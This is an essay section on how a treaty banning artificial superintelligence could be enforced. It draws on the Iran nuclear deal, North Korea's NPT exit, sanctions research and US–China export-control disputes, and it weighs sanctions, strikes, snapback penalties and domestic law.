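The important difference between CFCs and ASI is that CFC users had a full substitute, since a refrigerator works just as well with another coolant. Ordinary AI might give a country many of the economic benefits it hoped to get from ASI, which is one reason MIRI's draft lets people keep using today's systems. But a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals would have no substitute for ASI.

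ASI also has more military value than gas, which great powers found easy to give up because it was of little use to them in war. Unlike missiles, AI chips have lawful uses, so inspectors can't simply require their destruction. Chlorine posed the same problem in Syria because, unlike sarin, it has ordinary civilian uses.

The cheating in the successful cases was also reversible. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production may have slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, and the Chinese government was then able to close the factories. A few dozen extra Russian missiles did not prevent the US from building its own. If a state used several years of secret work to build ASI, other countries might have no way to undo it.

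The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the closest match among the failures, because the Soviet Union hid its weapons work inside an apparently civilian industry. But a large data centre is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory, so a ban on ASI should be easier to monitor for as long as ASI needs that much equipment. In the meantime, states might respond as they did to the naval treaty. Navies turned from battleships to cruisers, and AI developers under a limit on computing power would have good reason to turn to better algorithms. A government that expected to leave the treaty could also have its designs ready on the day the treaty expired.

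## Whether violators and states that leave could be punished

Governments have often done little after catching a state violating a treaty. Under a superintelligence treaty, punishing China or the US would be much harder than punishing a smaller country. A state that leaves lawfully or never joins may not have broken any rule.

### What the US and China can do to each other

The Security Council can't act against the US or China because both have vetoes, so each would mostly have to rely on its own leverage over the other. The US and its allies control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory equipment. It also produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation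 after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Both countries used this leverage in 2025. In April, as American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145 percent, China began requiring licences to export some rare earths. Carmakers ran short of rare-earth magnets within weeks, and the two governments agreed in May to cut their tariffs. The US then accused China of releasing rare earths too slowly and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up licensing.

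The US and China did much the same in the autumn. In late September the US extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, because those firms had been using subsidiaries to get around the list. China widened its rare-earth controls in October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

China's threat therefore persuaded the US to stop closing a loophole in its chip controls. This is a bad sign for a treaty on ASI, because the US might give way again if it tried to punish a Chinese breach by withholding chips.

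In November 2026 the US imposed new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits violated understandings between the two presidents, but it still extended the pause on its own new rare earth controls until 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

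So each country can hurt the other within weeks, which could help deter small breaches. But the 2025 dispute was over tariffs and licences, and neither country gave up anything it considered vital.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, explains why this matters. It takes three conditions for successful economic pressure from William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft:

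- The country applying the pressure needs the trade less than its target does.
- The target can't buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price.
- The demand is small enough for the target to accept.

The essay argues that American pressure on China over the last decade met none of these conditions. That seems too strong for the second condition, since China still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines anywhere. The third condition is the main problem for ASI. If Chinese leaders thought ASI would decide whether their government survived, losing access to American chips would probably not stop them. Losing access to Chinese gallium would probably not stop American leaders who thought the same about their own government.

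Rented computing power gives the US somewhat better leverage than chips it has already sold. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad. The owners could cut off access in a day. But a government planning to cheat would presumably move its secret project to chips at home first.

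### Sanctions on smaller states

If only the US and China stopped, a smaller state could eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that most smaller states would join a treaty led by those two countries, and that sanctions could bring in some of the reluctant ones.

The best-known data on sanctions come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and three co-authors. The 2007 edition rates 34 percent of 204 cases since the First World War as at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest change of policy, but only around 30 percent of the time for most larger goals, which would probably include getting a state to give up ASI.

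Even a success rate of 34 percent may be too high. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

But a count of imposed sanctions leaves out governments that gave in to a threat. Another dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes threats for this reason. Nicholas Miller, who studies nuclear proliferation, argues that American sanctions policy has worked mainly by deterring states that depend on the US from starting a nuclear weapons programme. The states that start one anyway tend to have less to lose from sanctions, so the record of imposed sanctions makes them look less effective than they are.

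Pressure can work quickly on a dependent state, as it did on Taiwan. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant fled to the US. American officials then demanded that Taiwan end its weapons work, and Taiwan shut down its main research reactor that year.

Sanctions often take years to work. In the 1990 edition of Hufbauer's study, successful sanctions lasted 2.9 years on average, and failed ones lasted eight. A project with 10,000 hidden H100 chips would need about four years to perform 10^27 training operations, so sanctions that took the average 2.9 years to succeed could stop it if inspectors found it within the first year. A project with 100,000 chips would need only five months, so sanctions would almost certainly be too slow.

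Norris's conditions are more favourable against most other countries than against China. Most countries depend on the US and China far more than the reverse, and none can make advanced AI chips entirely by itself. If the US and China both cut off a mid-sized country, it would have nowhere else to buy the chips. A treaty that both powers wanted could therefore probably be enforced against nearly everyone else, though not against a country that one of them chose to protect.

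### Iran: inspections, a deal and then bombs

Iran is the most informative case of enforcement against a smaller state, because other governments have tried inspections, sanctions, a negotiated deal and force.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found that Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA can't punish violations; as Wasil and colleagues explain, it can only report them to its members and the Security Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation.

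The US and Europe later cut off much of Iran's oil trade and banking. In July 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the US, Europe, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a bomb normally needs about 90), keep only a small stockpile and allow extensive inspections. In return, it would get relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

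Pressure had worked, but it had taken almost 13 years. That was soon enough only because Iran had not rushed to build a weapon.

The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Any state offered sanctions relief in return for giving up ASI could point to this, because compliance is worth less if the sanctions may be brought back anyway.

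On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing Iran. The US joined later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

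The UN sanctions returned in September 2025. On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran later closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. In June the US and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the US would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

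That has not settled the nuclear question. In October the US and Iran were both threatening to escalate while saying they still wanted an agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). In November Trump said the US did not need a deal.

In Iran, the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency can't verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but nobody has checked it for about a year and a half.

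Iran says it can't discuss inspections while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the US, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee has said members would quickly pass a law to withdraw once the leadership decided to.

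### What Iran shows about force

The strikes clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But the uranium remained, and other governments knew less about it than before. Iran breached its obligations by refusing inspections, but the bombing gave it a reason to refuse. Force and inspections may therefore be hard to combine, because a government that expects a foreign air force to use inspectors' findings to choose targets will be reluctant to let the inspectors in.

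Strikes on countries other than Iran have had different results. Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The effect of a strike seems to depend a lot on whether the target still wants the weapon and has the means to start again.

A data centre might be a better target than a uranium stockpile. Iran could hide its uranium in tunnels, whereas a project that lost 100,000 chips would have trouble replacing them if suppliers refused to sell it more. But someone could copy the finished model and hide the copies before the attack, as Iran could with its uranium.

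The war also hurt the country doing the punishing. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in the midterm elections, though Trump said he would "do it again". An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would be far more dangerous, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

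### Three ways out of a treaty

North Korea left the NPT under a clause that requires three months' notice to other members. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, just after expelling inspectors, it revived the 1993 notice and said only one day of the three months remained. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid.

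The UN Security Council imposed its first major sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. The sanctions later became some of the heaviest in the world, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea now has around 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Other governments had more than three and a half years between North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, and they spent much of that time negotiating. They could still respond after the test because a few crude bombs did not make North Korea stronger than everyone else. They might not have that chance if a state left a treaty on superintelligence and succeeded in building it.

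A state that wants to leave a treaty can sometimes wait for it to expire. New START limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two had already used, and it expired without a replacement on 5 February 2026, so neither side had to withdraw or explain itself. A temporary pacing agreement could lapse in the same way.

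Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 landmine treaty because of Russia, which had never joined and had used huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. All five gave notice in 2025 and were out by late February 2026. They followed the treaty's rules for leaving and faced some criticism but no serious penalty.

These were democracies with good records of keeping treaties, and they left because they feared a neighbour that wasn't bound. If either the US or China stayed out of a treaty on ASI, its rivals might well leave for the same reason.

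### Could a treaty forbid leaving?

A treaty can make leaving unlawful. The landmine treaty partly does this, because a state's withdrawal can't take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. So Ukraine, which was at war, said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead of leaving it. Several members objected that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, but Ukraine suffered no serious penalty.

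Under the Vienna Convention, a state normally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that it couldn't do so without every other party's consent. North Korea remained a party, but this did very little for its citizens.

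A ban on leaving wouldn't physically stop a state from leaving, but it would make departure a breach of the treaty. Other governments could then respond at once, without first arguing over whether the state had done anything wrong. But the US and China would be more reluctant to sign a treaty they could never legally leave, especially while nobody knows how AI will develop.

A penalty for leaving seems more practical. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. There is a precedent in nuclear trade. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left its inspection agreement. Chip suppliers could write similar terms into their contracts, or lease chips instead of selling them. They would still have to collect the chips from an unwilling government, so leasing works best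 for chips in a third country, where the owner can turn them off.

A treaty doesn't bind states that never join, so they are harder to penalise under it. Members could still refuse to trade chips with them, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members.

### Forty members without the great powers

The landmine treaty entered into force with 40 ratifications, the same number the UGPT would need, and did a lot of good even though the US, China and Russia never joined. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

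Forty countries without advanced AI companies could achieve much less against ASI, because their restraint wouldn't stop the companies most likely to build it. They might create a norm against building it, or have a treaty ready for the great powers to join after an accident, which could save years of negotiation. But these steps would help only if the US and China changed their minds in time.

It would matter a lot which countries joined. If the forty included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, they would control the most advanced lithography machines, many other chipmaking tools and most of the fast memory that AI chips need. By refusing to export these for ASI projects, they could slow the US and China. (Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced processors, isn't a UN member, so it couldn't count towards the forty.)

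But these countries can also be pressured. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order about seven weeks after issuing it. The US would have even more leverage, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all rely on it for defence. A small group of suppliers could probably hold out only if they acted together and a great power supported them.

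### Why governments might not punish

After a breach, governments may be tempted to forgive the violator. The threat of punishment has already failed to deter it, so punishing it now would have definite costs, such as lost exports and higher prices, and might bring no benefit.

The usual reason for governments to punish a violator is to deter the next one. This is a good reason to respond to small breaches, such as an undeclared group of chips. It is weaker near the end of a race to superintelligence, because if the violator succeeds in building it, there may be no later breach to deter.

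A government considering an attack on a secret project faces a further problem of timing. Suppose that preventing a rival from getting ASI is worth 100 to it. The benefit of attacking is then 100, times the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, times the chance that the attack stops it. These figures are invented:

| Months into a 24-month project | Chance it succeeds if left alone | Chance an attack stops it | Expected benefit | Expected cost of retaliation | Balance |
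|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 80% | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| 12 | 60% | 70% | 42 | 30 | +12 |
| 21 | 90% | 30% | 27 | 60 | −33 |

After three months the project might still fail on its own, so the case for attacking is weak. After 21 months the danger is obvious, but the state may have copied its model to other sites and may be able to use it to retaliate. In this example, the best time to attack is around the middle, when the evidence is still disputable, so a government that waited to be sure would act too late.

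The damage from retaliation may not rise this steeply. If the project produced nothing useful as a weapon until it was complete, an attack could remain worthwhile until quite late. But a cheating state would have good reason to make other governments think it was already too dangerous to attack.

### Automatic penalties

A penalty is more credible if it takes effect unless someone stops it. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a procedure called "snapback". If a party to the deal complained to the Security Council that Iran had seriously failed to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single member could ensure that the sanctions returned, and none could use its veto to block them.

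The Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism worked as designed in 2025. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, and the UN sanctions were legally back a month later, despite opposition from Russia and China. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years by then, and the penalty became automatic only after the three governments decided to ask for it. Russia and China also weakened the restored sanctions by refusing to recognise them.

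A treaty on ASI could remove the first delay by tying penalties to facts that are hard to dispute. For example, if a country refused to let inspectors into a site within the agreed time, its chip deliveries could stop the same day. A mistake would also trigger a penalty, so the automatic ones should probably be mild and easy to reverse. The US and China would also be harder to bind than Iran was under snapback. Iran had no veto and could not stop other states from reimposing sanctions, while the US or China could order its companies to ignore the rule.

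### Penalties that pay the enforcer

Governments are more willing to impose a penalty that benefits them. For example, if a pacing agreement cut a violator's allowance of computing power, the other countries could divide the difference among themselves. But they would also gain from false accusations, so someone neutral would have to judge the evidence. And if the violator ignored its smaller allowance, the other countries would still be using their larger ones to build more AI.

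A cash deposit avoids that last problem. Each country could place money in banks abroad and lose it to the others if it cheated. Europe's experience with Russian money suggests that collecting the deposit might still be difficult. After the invasion of Ukraine, European governments froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. They argued for months about using the money to back a loan to Ukraine, then in December 2025 borrowed €90 billion for the loan instead. Belgium, which held most of the assets, had feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. Countries that agreed to a deposit in advance would have a better legal basis for taking it, but a great power could still retaliate. The deposit would also be small compared with the value a government might place on ASI.

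### Enforcement at home

The last option is for each country to make the treaty part of its criminal law and have its own police and courts enforce it against companies and engineers. This relies less on governments punishing each other. There would be few companies to watch, since China Focus estimates that about two dozen organisations in the US and China hold the most advanced chips and models.

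Domestic law could also slow a country's exit. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did with the INF Treaty. But if Congress had passed the limit on AI training as an ordinary law, a president who withdrew from the treaty couldn't repeal that law alone. The president could tell prosecutors to ignore violations, or pardon the people involved, but a company's lawyers would worry about what the next administration might do.

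China has no independent courts that could hold its leaders to a treaty, but its central government can enforce rules very effectively against companies and local officials when it wants to. During a campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Similar teams could stop a provincial government from protecting a favoured AI company, but they wouldn't investigate a project that the leadership had ordered.

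Domestic enforcement would work best against companies that broke the rules without their government's approval. It would also make a secret government project somewhat harder in the US, where the president would need hundreds of people to break the law.
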